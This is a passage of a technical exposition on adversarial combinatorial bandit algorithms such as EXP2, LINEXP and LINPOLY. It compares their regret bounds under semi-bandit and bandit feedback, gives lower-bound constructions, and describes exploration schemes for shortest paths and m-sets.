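LINPOLY's per-round term keeps part of the weights. Coordinate i contributes at most (ηq/2)(wᵢℓ(i))^(1/q), where q > 1 is now LINPOLY's exponent. With q = 1, these contributions would total at most η/2, as under full information, but the start-up term d/(η(q − 1)) would be infinite. Audibert and colleagues choose q = 1 + 1/ln d, which makes the start-up term (d ln d)/η and raises the sum of (wᵢℓ(i))^(1/q) to at most e, about 2.72.

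| Adversary | EXP2 | LINEXP | LINPOLY |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | √(2d³n ln 2) | d√(2n) | 2d√n (q = 2) |
| L2 | d√(2n ln 2) | d√(2n) | √(2edn ln(ed)) |

The lower bounds of order d√n and √(dn) from the full-information game still apply, because a forecaster that sees every coordinate's loss can ignore those of the coordinates it did not choose. So LINEXP and LINPOLY are optimal up to a constant for the hardest set against L-infinity adversaries, and LINPOLY is within a factor of order √(ln d) of optimal against L2 adversaries.

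If every action has m ones, LINEXP's start-up term is (m ln(d/m))/η and its per-round term is at most ηd/2, which gives regret of at most √(2mdn ln(d/m)) against L-infinity adversaries. Audibert and colleagues remove the logarithm in their 2013 paper with LINPOLY and q = 2, in the same way as INF removes it from the bound for Exp3. The square roots of d weights that sum to m add up to at most √(md), so the regret is at most

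2√(md)/η + ηn√(md) = 2√(2mdn) at η = √(2/n).

This is smaller than LINEXP's bound only if d is more than about 55 times m.

The matching lower bound comes from m bandit problems played in parallel, each with d/m actions. Each problem forces regret of order √(nd/m), so together they force regret of order √(mdn). This establishes the rate for the hardest set with given m and d. For m-sets the argument needs another step, because the forecaster may take several items from one group and none from another. Wen (2025) explains in *Adversarial Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Graph Feedback* that a forecaster that draws too often from one group takes inferior items there, each of which adds to its regret. Wen credits the lower bound for m-sets to work from 2018.

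Recent papers have left this rate unchanged. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) still cites the 2013 mirror descent method as minimax-optimal for actions of equal size. *A Further Efficient Algorithm with Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reaches √(mdn) on m-sets without any projection. Its forecaster adds heavy-tailed random noise to the estimated totals and takes the m best items. It then repeats the random choice until item i comes up again, which takes 1/q(i) repetitions on average, where q(i) is the probability of choosing the item. This average is the factor the loss estimate needs, so the forecaster never computes q(i) itself. A refined version of this resampling takes time of order md(log(d/m) + 1) per round, compared with d² for the original. For general action sets, the earlier guarantee for such forecasters was of order m√(dn log(d/m)),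 the same as for EXP2.

### What the hidden coordinates cost

Against L-infinity adversaries, seeing only the losses of the chosen coordinates increases regret by at most a constant factor on the hardest set with d coordinates. For fixed m, the increase can be much larger. LINEXP's bound grows from m√(2n ln(d/m)) to √(2mdn ln(d/m)), a factor of √(d/m). With d = 10,000, m = 100 and a million rounds, that bound rises from about 303,000 to 3.03 million, and LINPOLY's bound is 2.83 million.

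The two statements are compatible because, in the hardest sets, m is close to a fixed share of d. Each stage of the chain is a two-armed bandit, and the forecaster sees one of the two delays in every round. It therefore collects information about half as fast as under full information, which changes only the constant. If m is 100 and d is 10,000, the forecaster sees 1% of the coordinates per round and needs correspondingly longer to find the good ones.

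When m exceeds d/2, even √(mdn) is too pessimistic for m-sets. A forecaster that takes 99 of 100 items misses only one loss per round. Zimmert, Luo and Wei (2019), in *Beating Stochastic and Adversarial Semi-bandits Optimally and Simultaneously*, show that semi-bandit feedback is then no harder than full information, up to a constant. They use the convex function

Σᵢ (−√wᵢ + γ(1 − wᵢ) ln(1 − wᵢ)),

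with a parameter γ of at most 1. For a rarely chosen item the square root dominates, as in INF. An item with a weight near 1 is almost always visible, and there the entropy of 1 − wᵢ dominates, which suits full information. The same forecaster has regret of order d√n on the full hypercube with losses between −1 and 1, which also matches the full-information rate.

Wen studies the cases in between, where choosing one item also reveals the losses of certain others. A website might infer from a click on one brand of tissues how a visitor would have reacted to a similar brand. Let α be the size of the largest group of items in which none reveals another. In long games, the minimax regret for m-sets is then of order

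m√n + √(αmn),

up to logarithmic factors. Semi-bandit feedback corresponds to α = d and full information to α = 1. Extra information therefore stops helping, apart from logarithms, once α has fallen to about m.

In these intermediate cases, the regret depends on how the forecaster turns its weights into a random action. Under full information and semi-bandit feedback, any distribution with mean w gives the same guarantee. Under Wen's feedback, however, a forecaster that always draws items in fixed blocks can have regret of order m√(αn), because items in a block may reveal the same losses. On m-sets, drawing items with negative correlations avoids this.

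### Is EXP2 provably suboptimal here too?

The 2011 paper calls EXP2 provably suboptimal against L-infinity adversaries under both full information and semi-bandit feedback, but the theorem it cites covers only full information. Audibert and colleagues restrict the claim to that case in 2013. The survey by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi repeats the claim for "the combinatorial setting" in general, without a new proof. Fan and colleagues analyse only full information, and no later proof for semi-bandit feedback seems to have appeared.

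The full-information theorem does not imply the semi-bandit claim. A lower bound for all forecasters still holds when they see less, but this theorem covers only EXP2 with true losses, and EXP2 with estimated losses is a different forecaster. The published proof also fails with estimated losses. In that proof, each action consists of d/4 of the first d/2 coordinates and one of two blocks, and the alternating losses bring the blocks back to an exact tie every two rounds. The estimated block totals depend on which block EXP2 played, so these ties disappear.

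An adversary that reacts to past draws, as the 2013 definition of the game allows, can replace the alternation. In every round it puts a loss of 1 on each coordinate of the block that EXP2 is currently more likely to choose. Let x be the difference between the logarithms of the two block weights. If EXP2 plays the likelier block, which happens with probability at least 1/2, that block's log-weight falls by at least ηd/4. The distances |x| before and after this change therefore add up to at least ηd/4, so one of them is at least ηd/8. At such a distance, EXP2 plays the losing block with probability at least 1/2 + ½ tanh(ηd/16). On average, the better block loses in at most half of the rounds. Adding up pairs of consecutive rounds gives

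regret ≥ (nd/32) · tanh(ηd/16).

This has the same form as the full-information bound, with a smaller constant.

The steady losses also need a new argument, because EXP2's probabilities now follow a random path. Let d/4 of the first d/2 coordinates have loss 0 in every round and the other d/4 have loss 1, and let W be the total weight of all subsets EXP2 can choose there. At the start, W is the number of subsets, and ln W is close to (d/2) ln 2 for large d. By the convexity of the exponential function, ln W falls in each round by at most η times the loss EXP2 actually incurs. There are two possibilities at the end of the game:

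- If ln W has fallen by at least half, EXP2 has lost at least (d ln 2)/(4η).
- If it has not, EXP2's distribution over subsets still has at least half of its initial entropy. This is possible only if at least about 11% of the coordinates it picks have loss 1, on average over its current distribution. Because W never rises, this was true in every earlier round as well, and the expected losses add up to about 0.027nd.

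One of these outcomes has probability at least 1/2, and the best subset loses nothing, so the regret is at least half the smaller of the two amounts. As in the full-information proof, one bound rises with η and the other falls. Multiplying them shows that EXP2's worst-case regret is at least about 0.011 d^(3/2)√n for every η, if d is large and n ≥ d.

The claim in the 2011 paper is therefore correct, at least against reactive adversaries. EXP2's upper bound of √(2d³n ln 2) is tight up to a constant factor, and its worst-case regret on this set is larger than LINEXP's by a factor of order √d.

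### Almost symmetric sets

EXP2's bound of d√(2n ln 2) against L2 adversaries assumes that the losses of all coordinates can add up to d, which is impossible on many sets. Audibert and colleagues call a set almost symmetric of order k if no action has more than k ones and some distribution over the actions uses every coordinate with probability at least k/(2d). The m-sets are almost symmetric of order m, since a random m-set uses each item with probability m/d.

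An action drawn from such a distribution has an expected loss of at least k/(2d) times Σᵢ ℓ(i). Under the L2 limit this is at most 1, so the coordinate losses add up to at most 2d/k. Since ln |S| is at most k(1 + ln(d/k)), EXP2's regret is at most

k(1 + ln(d/k))/η + ηnd/k = 2√(dn(1 + ln(d/k))) at the best η.

This is at most of order √(dn log d), without the logarithm if k is a fixed fraction of d. LINEXP has a bound of the same order. On the chain of 20 stages, the two delays of each stage are equally likely under a uniform draw, so the losses add up to at most 2. EXP2's regret over 10,000 rounds is then at most 745, compared with 4,710 from the general bound.

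LINPOLY with q = 2 removes the logarithm from the regret bound for every almost symmetric set. Its start-up term is at most 2√(kd)/η. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σᵢ √wᵢ ℓ(i)² ≤ √(Σᵢ wᵢℓ(i) · Σᵢ ℓ(i)³) ≤ √(2d/k). Together, these bounds give regret of at most about 3.4√(dn). The remaining √(ln d) gap for the hardest set can therefore come only from sets that are not almost symmetric.

One such set combines a choice of d/4 of the first d/2 coordinates with a choice of exactly one of the other d/2. Each of those other coordinates has an average probability of 2/d, far below the required share of about 1/8 when d is large. An L2 adversary can give all of them a loss of 1 at once.

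EXP2 makes the two choices independently but with the same learning rate. The second choice is a bandit problem with d/2 actions, where the reactive adversary against Exp3 forces regret of about ηnd/4 in long games when η is small compared with 1/d. For the first choice, steady losses of 0 and 4/d satisfy the L2 limit, and the entropy argument again gives regret of at least (d ln 2)/(8η) if the game is long enough. Larger learning rates do not help, because they make the regret grow linearly with n.

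EXP2's regret on this set is therefore at least about 0.15 d√n in long games, while LINPOLY guarantees at most √(2edn ln(ed)). So EXP2 is not optimal for the hardest set with semi-bandit feedback, although it is against L2 adversaries under full information. Because of the constants, however, this lower bound exceeds LINPOLY's guarantee only when d is above roughly 2,200.

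## Seeing only the total loss of a structured action

Under bandit feedback, a forecaster that routes packets learns only the total delay of each trip. It can still estimate the delay on every link, because routes overlap and a slow link raises the totals of all the routes that use it. EXP2 with such estimates has regret of order √(dn ln |S|) against L2 adversaries, which is close to the best possible guarantee for the hardest set. It is also close to optimal for the hardest set against L-infinity adversaries, although it is clearly suboptimal against them when it gets more detailed feedback.

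### Estimating d losses from one number

Suppose the forecaster plays action v with probability p(v), and let

P = Σᵥ p(v) v vᵀ.

The entry of this matrix in row i and column j is the probability that the chosen action uses both coordinate i and coordinate j. If the forecaster plays V and observes the total loss L = ℓ·V, it estimates the loss vector as

ℓ̃ = P⁻¹ V L.

The average of V L is the average of V Vᵀℓ, which is Pℓ, so P⁻¹V L equals ℓ on average. If the actions don't span all d dimensions, P has no inverse, but a pseudo-inverse still gives loss estimates that are right on average for the actions in S. The bounds below then hold with d replaced by the dimension that S spans, which is 21 instead of 40 for the chain of 20 stages with two links each.

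For example, a chain might have two stages. The first offers links 1 and 2, with delays of 0.2 and 0.6, and the second offers links 3 and 4, with delays of 0.1 and 0.3. If the forecaster picks each of the four routes with equal probability and observes a total delay of L, it estimates a loss of 3L for the route it played, L for each route that shares one link with it, and −L for the route that shares none.

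| Route played | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 1–4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2–3 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 2–4 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Average = true loss | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The regret analysis needs the average square of these estimates under the forecaster's own distribution. This is

Σᵥ p(v) (ℓ̃·v)² = ℓ̃ᵀ P ℓ̃ = L² · VᵀP⁻¹V.

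If no action's loss exceeds 1 in absolute value, the expectation is at most E[VᵀP⁻¹V] = tr(P⁻¹P) = d. Running Exp3 with every action as a separate arm would give a bound of |S| instead of d, and |S| is more than a million for the 20-stage chain.

### Negative estimates and deliberate exploration

The table contains negative estimates even though no delay is negative. Exp3 and EXP2 with semi-bandit feedback cannot produce negative estimates from non-negative losses, and their proofs rely on an inequality for exp(−x) that holds for every x ≥ 0. With negative estimates, the proof uses exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x², which holds for x ≥ −1. EXP2 must therefore keep η times each estimated loss at or above −1. Otherwise one unlucky draw could multiply an action's weight by a huge factor.

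An estimate can be this large only if the forecaster rarely plays actions that carry information about the action in question. EXP2 therefore follows its exponential weights with probability 1 − γ and draws from a fixed exploration distribution μ with probability γ. Let M be the matrix P computed for μ alone, and define the leverage of an action v as vᵀM⁻¹v. It is high if μ reveals little about the loss of v. If Λ is the highest leverage of any action, no estimate exceeds Λ/γ in absolute value, so γ = ηΛ is enough. Since exploration costs at most 2 per round when losses lie between −1 and 1, the regret is at most

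2γn + (ln |S|)/η + ηnd.

Three rules for choosing μ contributed to the method's development. In 2008, Dani and colleagues used a barycentric spanner, a set of d actions from which every action in S can be built as a weighted sum with weights between −1 and 1. The d actions whose matrix has the largest determinant in absolute value form one such set. Playing each action in the spanner with probability 1/d keeps the leverage of every action in S at or below d².

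In 2012, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi analysed ComBand, an algorithm that explores uniformly over S. With uniform exploration, Λ depends on S. For m-sets and the chain, all actions have the same leverage by symmetry, and this leverage is d because the average is always d. On the full hypercube, an action with j ones has leverage 4(j − j²/(d + 1)), which is at most d + 1.

Uniform exploration fails when a few actions differ from all the others. For example, if the 20-stage chain also has a direct link from start to destination, a uniform draw picks that link once in 1,048,577 rounds on average. No other path reveals the link's delay, so its leverage is also 1,048,577.

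Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Kakade, also in 2012, used the smallest-volume ellipsoid that encloses the actions. John's theorem, a result from convex geometry, guarantees that some distribution over the actions touching this ellipsoid gives no action leverage above d. No distribution can do better, because the average leverage is d. In the network with the direct link, where the dimension is 22, under one such distribution the forecaster plays the direct link with probability 1/22 and otherwise a random route through the chain.

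| Exploration rule | Highest leverage Λ | Regret bound at the best η |
|---|---|---|
| Barycentric spanner | at most d² | 2√((2d² + d) n ln \|S\|) |
| Uniform | depends on S | 2√((2Λ + d) n ln \|S\|) |
| John's ellipsoid | d | 2√(3dn ln \|S\|) |

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove the last bound. The rules differ only in how much exploration they require, since the per-round term ηnd is the same for all three. In the network with the direct link, the bound for uniform exploration exceeds 2n, the largest possible regret, until about 29 million rounds have been played. With John's exploration, the bound falls below 2n in fewer than 1,000 rounds.

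### The two upper bounds

An L2 adversary keeps every action's loss at or below 1, so EXP2 with John's exploration has regret at most 2√(3dn ln |S|) against it. Since ln |S| is at most d ln 2, this bound is at most of order d√n for every action set S. Under full information, the corresponding order was √(dn).

Against L-infinity adversaries an action can lose up to m. Dividing all losses by m, applying the bound and multiplying the regret by m gives

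2m√(3dn ln |S|) ≤ 2m^(3/2) √(3dn ln(ed/m)).

When m is a fixed share of d, this is of order d²√n.

For the 20-stage chain and 10,000 rounds, the bound against L2 adversaries is about 5,910. However, the chain doesn't need exploration. Suppose EXP2 draws its link at each of the k stages independently and observes a total delay of L. Its estimate for a route is then the sum of L/q over the links that the route shares with the played one, minus (k − 1)L, where q is the probability of choosing the shared link. The subtracted amount is the same for all routes and cancels in the weights, so EXP2 behaves as if every stage ran its own copy of Exp3 with L as its loss. The remaining L/q terms are never negative. This lowers the bound to 3,330, compared with 745 under semi-bandit feedback and 263 under full information.

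Each copy of Exp3 in this example learns from a total that also includes the delays of the other 19 stages. Those delays have the same distribution whichever link the copy chooses, so they make its estimates much noisier without biasing them. An L-infinity adversary can use this noise to increase the regret.

### A lower bound and a conjecture

Audibert and colleagues proved in 2013 that for n ≥ d ≥ 2m, there is a set of actions, each with m ones, on which every forecaster can be forced to have regret of at least 0.02 m√(dn). Choosing an action from this set amounts to playing m bandit problems in parallel, each with d/m arms. In each problem, one secret arm has loss 1 with probability 1/2 − ε, and every other arm has loss 1 with probability 1/2. All the losses are drawn independently.

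The forecaster sees only the sum of m such losses. The variance of this sum is about m/4, so noticing that one arm is better by ε takes on the order of m/ε² plays. Each arm gets about nm/d plays if the forecaster spreads them evenly. The secret arms therefore stay hidden when ε is around √(d/n), and missing them in m problems for n rounds adds regret on the order of mεn = m√(dn).

This left a gap of √(m log(d/m)) between the lower bound and the guarantee for EXP2. Audibert and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound was of the right order, which would make EXP2 suboptimal here too. They found this unsurprising because they had just proved EXP2 suboptimal under full information. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi had made a similar conjecture for shortest paths. To improve the upper bound, Audibert and colleagues suggested mirror descent with a convex function that, unlike those behind LINEXP and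 LINPOLY, does not treat the coordinates separately.

### The same noise on every coordinate

*Tight Bounds for Bandit Combinatorial Optimization* (Cohen, Hazan and Koren, 2017) disproved both conjectures by raising the lower bound to order m^(3/2)√(dn), up to a factor of √(log n). The proof uses the same m parallel problems and changes only the noise. In each round the adversary draws a single normal random number Z with standard deviation σ. Every arm in every problem has loss 1/2 + Z, except the m secret arms, which have loss 1/2 + Z − ε.

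An action that includes j secret arms has a total loss of

m/2 + mZ − jε.

The noise in this total has standard deviation σm, whereas m independent terms would give σ√m. Detecting a difference of ε therefore takes on the order of m²/ε² plays instead of m/ε², so the adversary can make ε larger by a factor of √m without revealing the secret arms.

Cohen and colleagues compare the real game with one in which problem j has no better arm. In the second game, the forecaster has no information about the secret position, so it plays the secret arm in an average of n/K rounds, where K = d/m is the number of arms. In the real game, each play of the secret arm shifts the observed total by ε. The relative entropy between the total's distributions with and without this shift is ε²/(2σ²m²). With independent coins, the bound of Audibert and colleagues on this relative entropy falls only as 1/m.

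Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions with a given relative entropy, then shows that the forecaster plays the secret arm on average at most

n/K + (εn/(2σm)) √(n/K)

times. With at least two arms per problem, the first term is at most n/2. Setting ε = σ√(md/(4n)) makes the second term n/4. In each of the m problems, the forecaster therefore misses the secret arm in at least a quarter of the rounds, and its regret is at least

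m · ε · n/4 = (σ/8) m^(3/2) √(dn).

Normal random variables are unbounded, but losses must lie between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues therefore let σ² = 1/(192 + 96 ln n), which is small enough that, with high probability, no loss leaves this range in any round. Cutting off the rare exceptions reduces the lower bound by at most half if n ≥ md. The factor √(log n) comes from the shrinking σ, and they suspected it was unnecessary. Ito and colleagues confirmed that it was in *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandit Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), using correlated losses that take only two values. They also showed that a forecaster can achieve regret of order m√(dn), up to logarithmic factors, if the losses on different coordinates are independent. The conjectured rate is therefore correct for independent noise, and the correlation accounts for the additional √m.

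Shared noise does not help the adversary under the other types of feedback, because a forecaster that sees individual losses can subtract one from another. The subtraction cancels Z and immediately reveals any secret arm among those observed.

The upper and lower bounds now have the same order up to a factor of √(log(d/m)), but their constants are far apart. For a million rounds, the lower bound's constant, σ/16, is about 0.0016, while the constant in EXP2's upper bound is about 4.5 when d = 2m. The new lower bound is so small that it exceeds the old one, 0.02 m√(dn), only when m is above roughly 155.

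### Why EXP2 is nearly optimal for the hardest set

EXP2's bound against L-infinity adversaries comes from treating them as L2 adversaries whose losses are m times as large. Under full information, this overstates the adversary's power, as LINEXP's smaller regret bound shows. Under bandit feedback, the adversary benefits from large totals even when all actions have nearly the same loss. The part of the loss common to all actions hides the small differences that the forecaster needs to detect, although it does not change the regret directly.

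Dividing all the losses in Cohen and colleagues' example by m gives an example for L2 adversaries, with regret of order √(mdn) up to the same logarithm. EXP2 is therefore within logarithmic factors of the best guarantee for the hardest set with given m and d, under either limit on the adversary. If m is not fixed, the minimax regret is of order d√n against L2 adversaries and d²√n against L-infinity adversaries. The stronger adversary thus increases the regret by a factor of d, compared with only √d under full information.

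The lower bound also applies to more familiar problems. For shortest paths, Cohen and colleagues build a network of m/2 layers, each with d/m parallel detours of two links. The adversary puts the noisy losses on the first link of each detour and zero on the second. For rankings, where the forecaster chooses items from a list to fill places, their bound holds if there are at least twice as many items as places.

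On the full hypercube, the same construction needs an addition, because the forecaster could choose a single coordinate and reduce the noise in its loss from a large multiple of Z to Z alone. If losses can be negative, the adversary can discourage this by giving half of the coordinates a steady loss of around −1/2, plus the shared noise. A forecaster that reduces its noise then misses most of the benefit of these negative losses, so it can't do this often in a long game without losing too much. Putta and Shetty prove a lower bound of order d²√n for the cube. Their upper bound for EXP2 with uniform exploration is 6d²√(n ln 2), so EXP2 is optimal on the cube up to a constant. It also runs in polynomial time, because both the exponential weights and the exploration distribution choose each coordinate independently.

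### Stages of very different sizes

EXP2 can still be far from optimal on a particular action set. On a chain, all its copies of Exp3 share one learning rate, but a stage with many links needs a lower rate than a stage with two links.

Let the stages have d₁, …, dₖ links. Against an L2 adversary with non-negative losses, the copy of Exp3 at stage j has regret of at most (ln dⱼ)/η + ηndⱼ/2. Adding up the stages gives EXP2's bound,

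(ln |S|)/η + ηnd/2 = √(2dn ln |S|) at the best η.

If each stage instead runs its own copy of INF, with the total delay as its loss, the regret is at most

2√(2n) · Σⱼ √dⱼ.

Maiti and colleagues prove a regret bound of the same order, up to logarithmic factors, that holds with high probability. They also prove a lower bound that matches it up to logarithmic factors, and note that their upper bound is much smaller than the one for exponential weights.

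The difference is largest when one stage has many links and the others have few. Suppose one stage has d/2 links and √d further stages have two links each. The sum of the √dⱼ is then of order √d, so separate forecasters have regret of order √(dn). The many small stages make ln |S| of order √d as well, so EXP2's bound is of order d^(3/4)√n, which is larger by a factor of d^(1/4).

This comparison is only between upper bounds, but EXP2 does incur the extra factor if it runs without exploration, which it can do on a chain. If η is too high, an adversary can use the large stage. In long games, the reactive adversary against Exp3 again forces regret of about ηnd/4 in that stage if η is small, and regret linear in n otherwise.

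If η is too low, the adversary uses the small stages. In each stage, it gives one link a loss of 1/√d in every round and the other a loss of zero, so no route loses more than 1 per round. EXP2 starts by choosing the worse link half of the time. The difference in loss shifts the logarithm of the links' weight ratio by only η/√d per round on average. Random fluctuations in this logarithm are negligible over the relevant period when n is large and η is near its best value. Each stage therefore adds about (ln 2)/η to the regret before EXP2 learns which link is better, and all √d stages together add about (√d ln 2)/η.

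The product of the two amounts does not depend on η, so EXP2's worst-case regret is at least about 0.42 d^(3/4)√n in long games. Running separate copies of INF guarantees regret of at most about 6√(dn). The lower bound for EXP2 exceeds this guarantee only if d is above roughly 43,000.

### Routes through a general network

In most networks, the forecaster can't divide the game into independent stages. Maiti and colleagues found an estimate for acyclic networks that, like the one for the chain, is never negative. The forecaster draws its route link by link, choosing the next link with a probability that depends only on the node it has reached. After observing a total loss L between −1 and 1, it assigns

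- (1 + L)/q(e) to each link e on the route, where q(e) is the probability of using e;
- (1 − L)/q(v) to each node v between the start and the destination, where q(v) is the probability of passing through v.

Links and nodes that the route does not use get an estimate of zero. To see why this works, let A(v) be the expected loss before node v and B(v) the expected loss after it, given that the route passes through v. The average loss of routes through v is A(v) + B(v). The average loss of routes that use a link e from u to v is A(u) + ℓ(e) + B(v). If we add the averages for a route's links and subtract those for its intermediate nodes, every A and B cancels, leaving only the link losses.

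The 1s in the estimates add a constant to each route's total that depends only on the number of links in the route. If all routes have the same length, this constant does not affect how they compare. If their lengths differ, Maiti and colleagues add extra coordinates to compensate.

Their forecaster runs mirror descent on these estimates with a sum of negative square roots, the same type of convex function as in INF. It adds a small number to each probability in the denominators, which keeps the estimates from becoming too large when the forecaster takes a very unlikely link, so it needs no separate exploration distribution. If the longest route has k links, the regret is of order √(kdn) with high probability, up to logarithmic factors.

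To replace k with ln |S|, they first rebuild the network. For each node, they mark the incoming link that carries the most routes from the start. Whenever a route takes an unmarked link, the number of ways to reach the current node at least doubles, so no route contains more than log₂ |S| unmarked links. The marked links form a tree, and shortcuts through chosen central nodes replace each long stretch of marked links with at most a few links. The new network has the same routes and nearly the same number of links. The regret is then of order √(dn ln |S|) up to logarithmic factors, which is also the order of EXP2's bound.

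Earlier algorithms achieved this rate in polynomial time or with high probability against reactive adversaries, but not both. Maiti and colleagues also show that among networks with at most d links and N routes, some network forces regret of order √(dn ln N/ln d). So EXP2 is nearly optimal for the hardest network of a given size, but the unequal stages show that it is not nearly optimal for every network. The optimal rate for an arbitrary fixed set S is still unknown.

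### An efficient method for m-sets

On m-sets, EXP2 has expected regret at most of order √(dmn log(d/m)) against the set that is best on average, when m is at most d/2 and no set's loss exceeds 1 in absolute value. Zimmert and Lattimore proved a high-probability guarantee of the same order against reactive adversaries, for exponential weights with a version of John's exploration. But a direct implementation of their method stores one weight for each of the C(d,m) sets.

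To account for uncertainty, a forecaster with such a guarantee subtracts η vᵀP⁻¹v from the estimated loss of each action v, which favours rarely observed actions, as in Exp3.P. This term contains products of pairs of coordinates, so the weight of an m-set is no longer a product of d item weights. The forecaster therefore loses the compact representation that makes EXP2 feasible.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues replace vᵀP⁻¹v with an upper bound,

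1 + Σᵢ (vᵢ − μᵢ)² / (μᵢ(1 − μᵢ)),

where μᵢ is now the probability that the forecaster chooses item i. It looks quadratic, but each vᵢ is 0 or 1 and therefore equal to its own square, which turns the expression into a constant plus a sum of item values. Subtracting a multiple of it changes only the d item weights. The average of the bound under the forecaster's distribution is d + 1, barely more than the average of d for the exact quantity, so the replacement does not change the order of the regret.

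The bound becomes very large if some μᵢ is close to 0 or 1. To prevent this, the algorithm projects the distribution after each exponential-weights update so that every μᵢ stays between λm/d and 1 − λ(1 − m/d), for a small λ. The projection chooses the permitted distribution with the smallest relative entropy to the updated one. Because the limits apply only to single items, the projection rescales each item's weight, and the weight of a set remains a product of item weights. An approximate version takes polynomial time.

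The projection replaces deliberate exploration. It keeps the leverage of every set at or below order d/λ, which a separate exploration distribution would otherwise have to ensure. The price is that the forecaster can never settle completely on the best set, and this adds at most 2λn to the bound. With λ of order √(d ln(|S|/δ)/n), the total regret is of order

√(dn ln(|S|/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For m ≤ d/2, this is √(dmn) up to logarithmic factors. The method of Maiti and colleagues gives m√(dn) when applied to a network that represents the m-sets, and their own statement for m-sets gives d√(mn). For d = 10,000 and m = 100, the new rate is lower than these by factors of 10 and 100, and it answers their question of whether an efficient algorithm could achieve it.

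Bacchiocchi and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order for small δ and long games, which extends their result for single actions to all m. Exponential weights with the projection therefore achieves the optimal high-probability regret against reactive adversaries on m-sets, up to a constant. The lower bound does not apply to expected regret against the set that is best on average, where INF avoids the logarithmic factor at least for m = 1.

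These guarantees only become useful in long games. With 10,000 items and sets of 100, EXP2's bound on the expected regret, 2√(3dn ln |S|), falls below the trivial limit of 2n only after about 17 million rounds.
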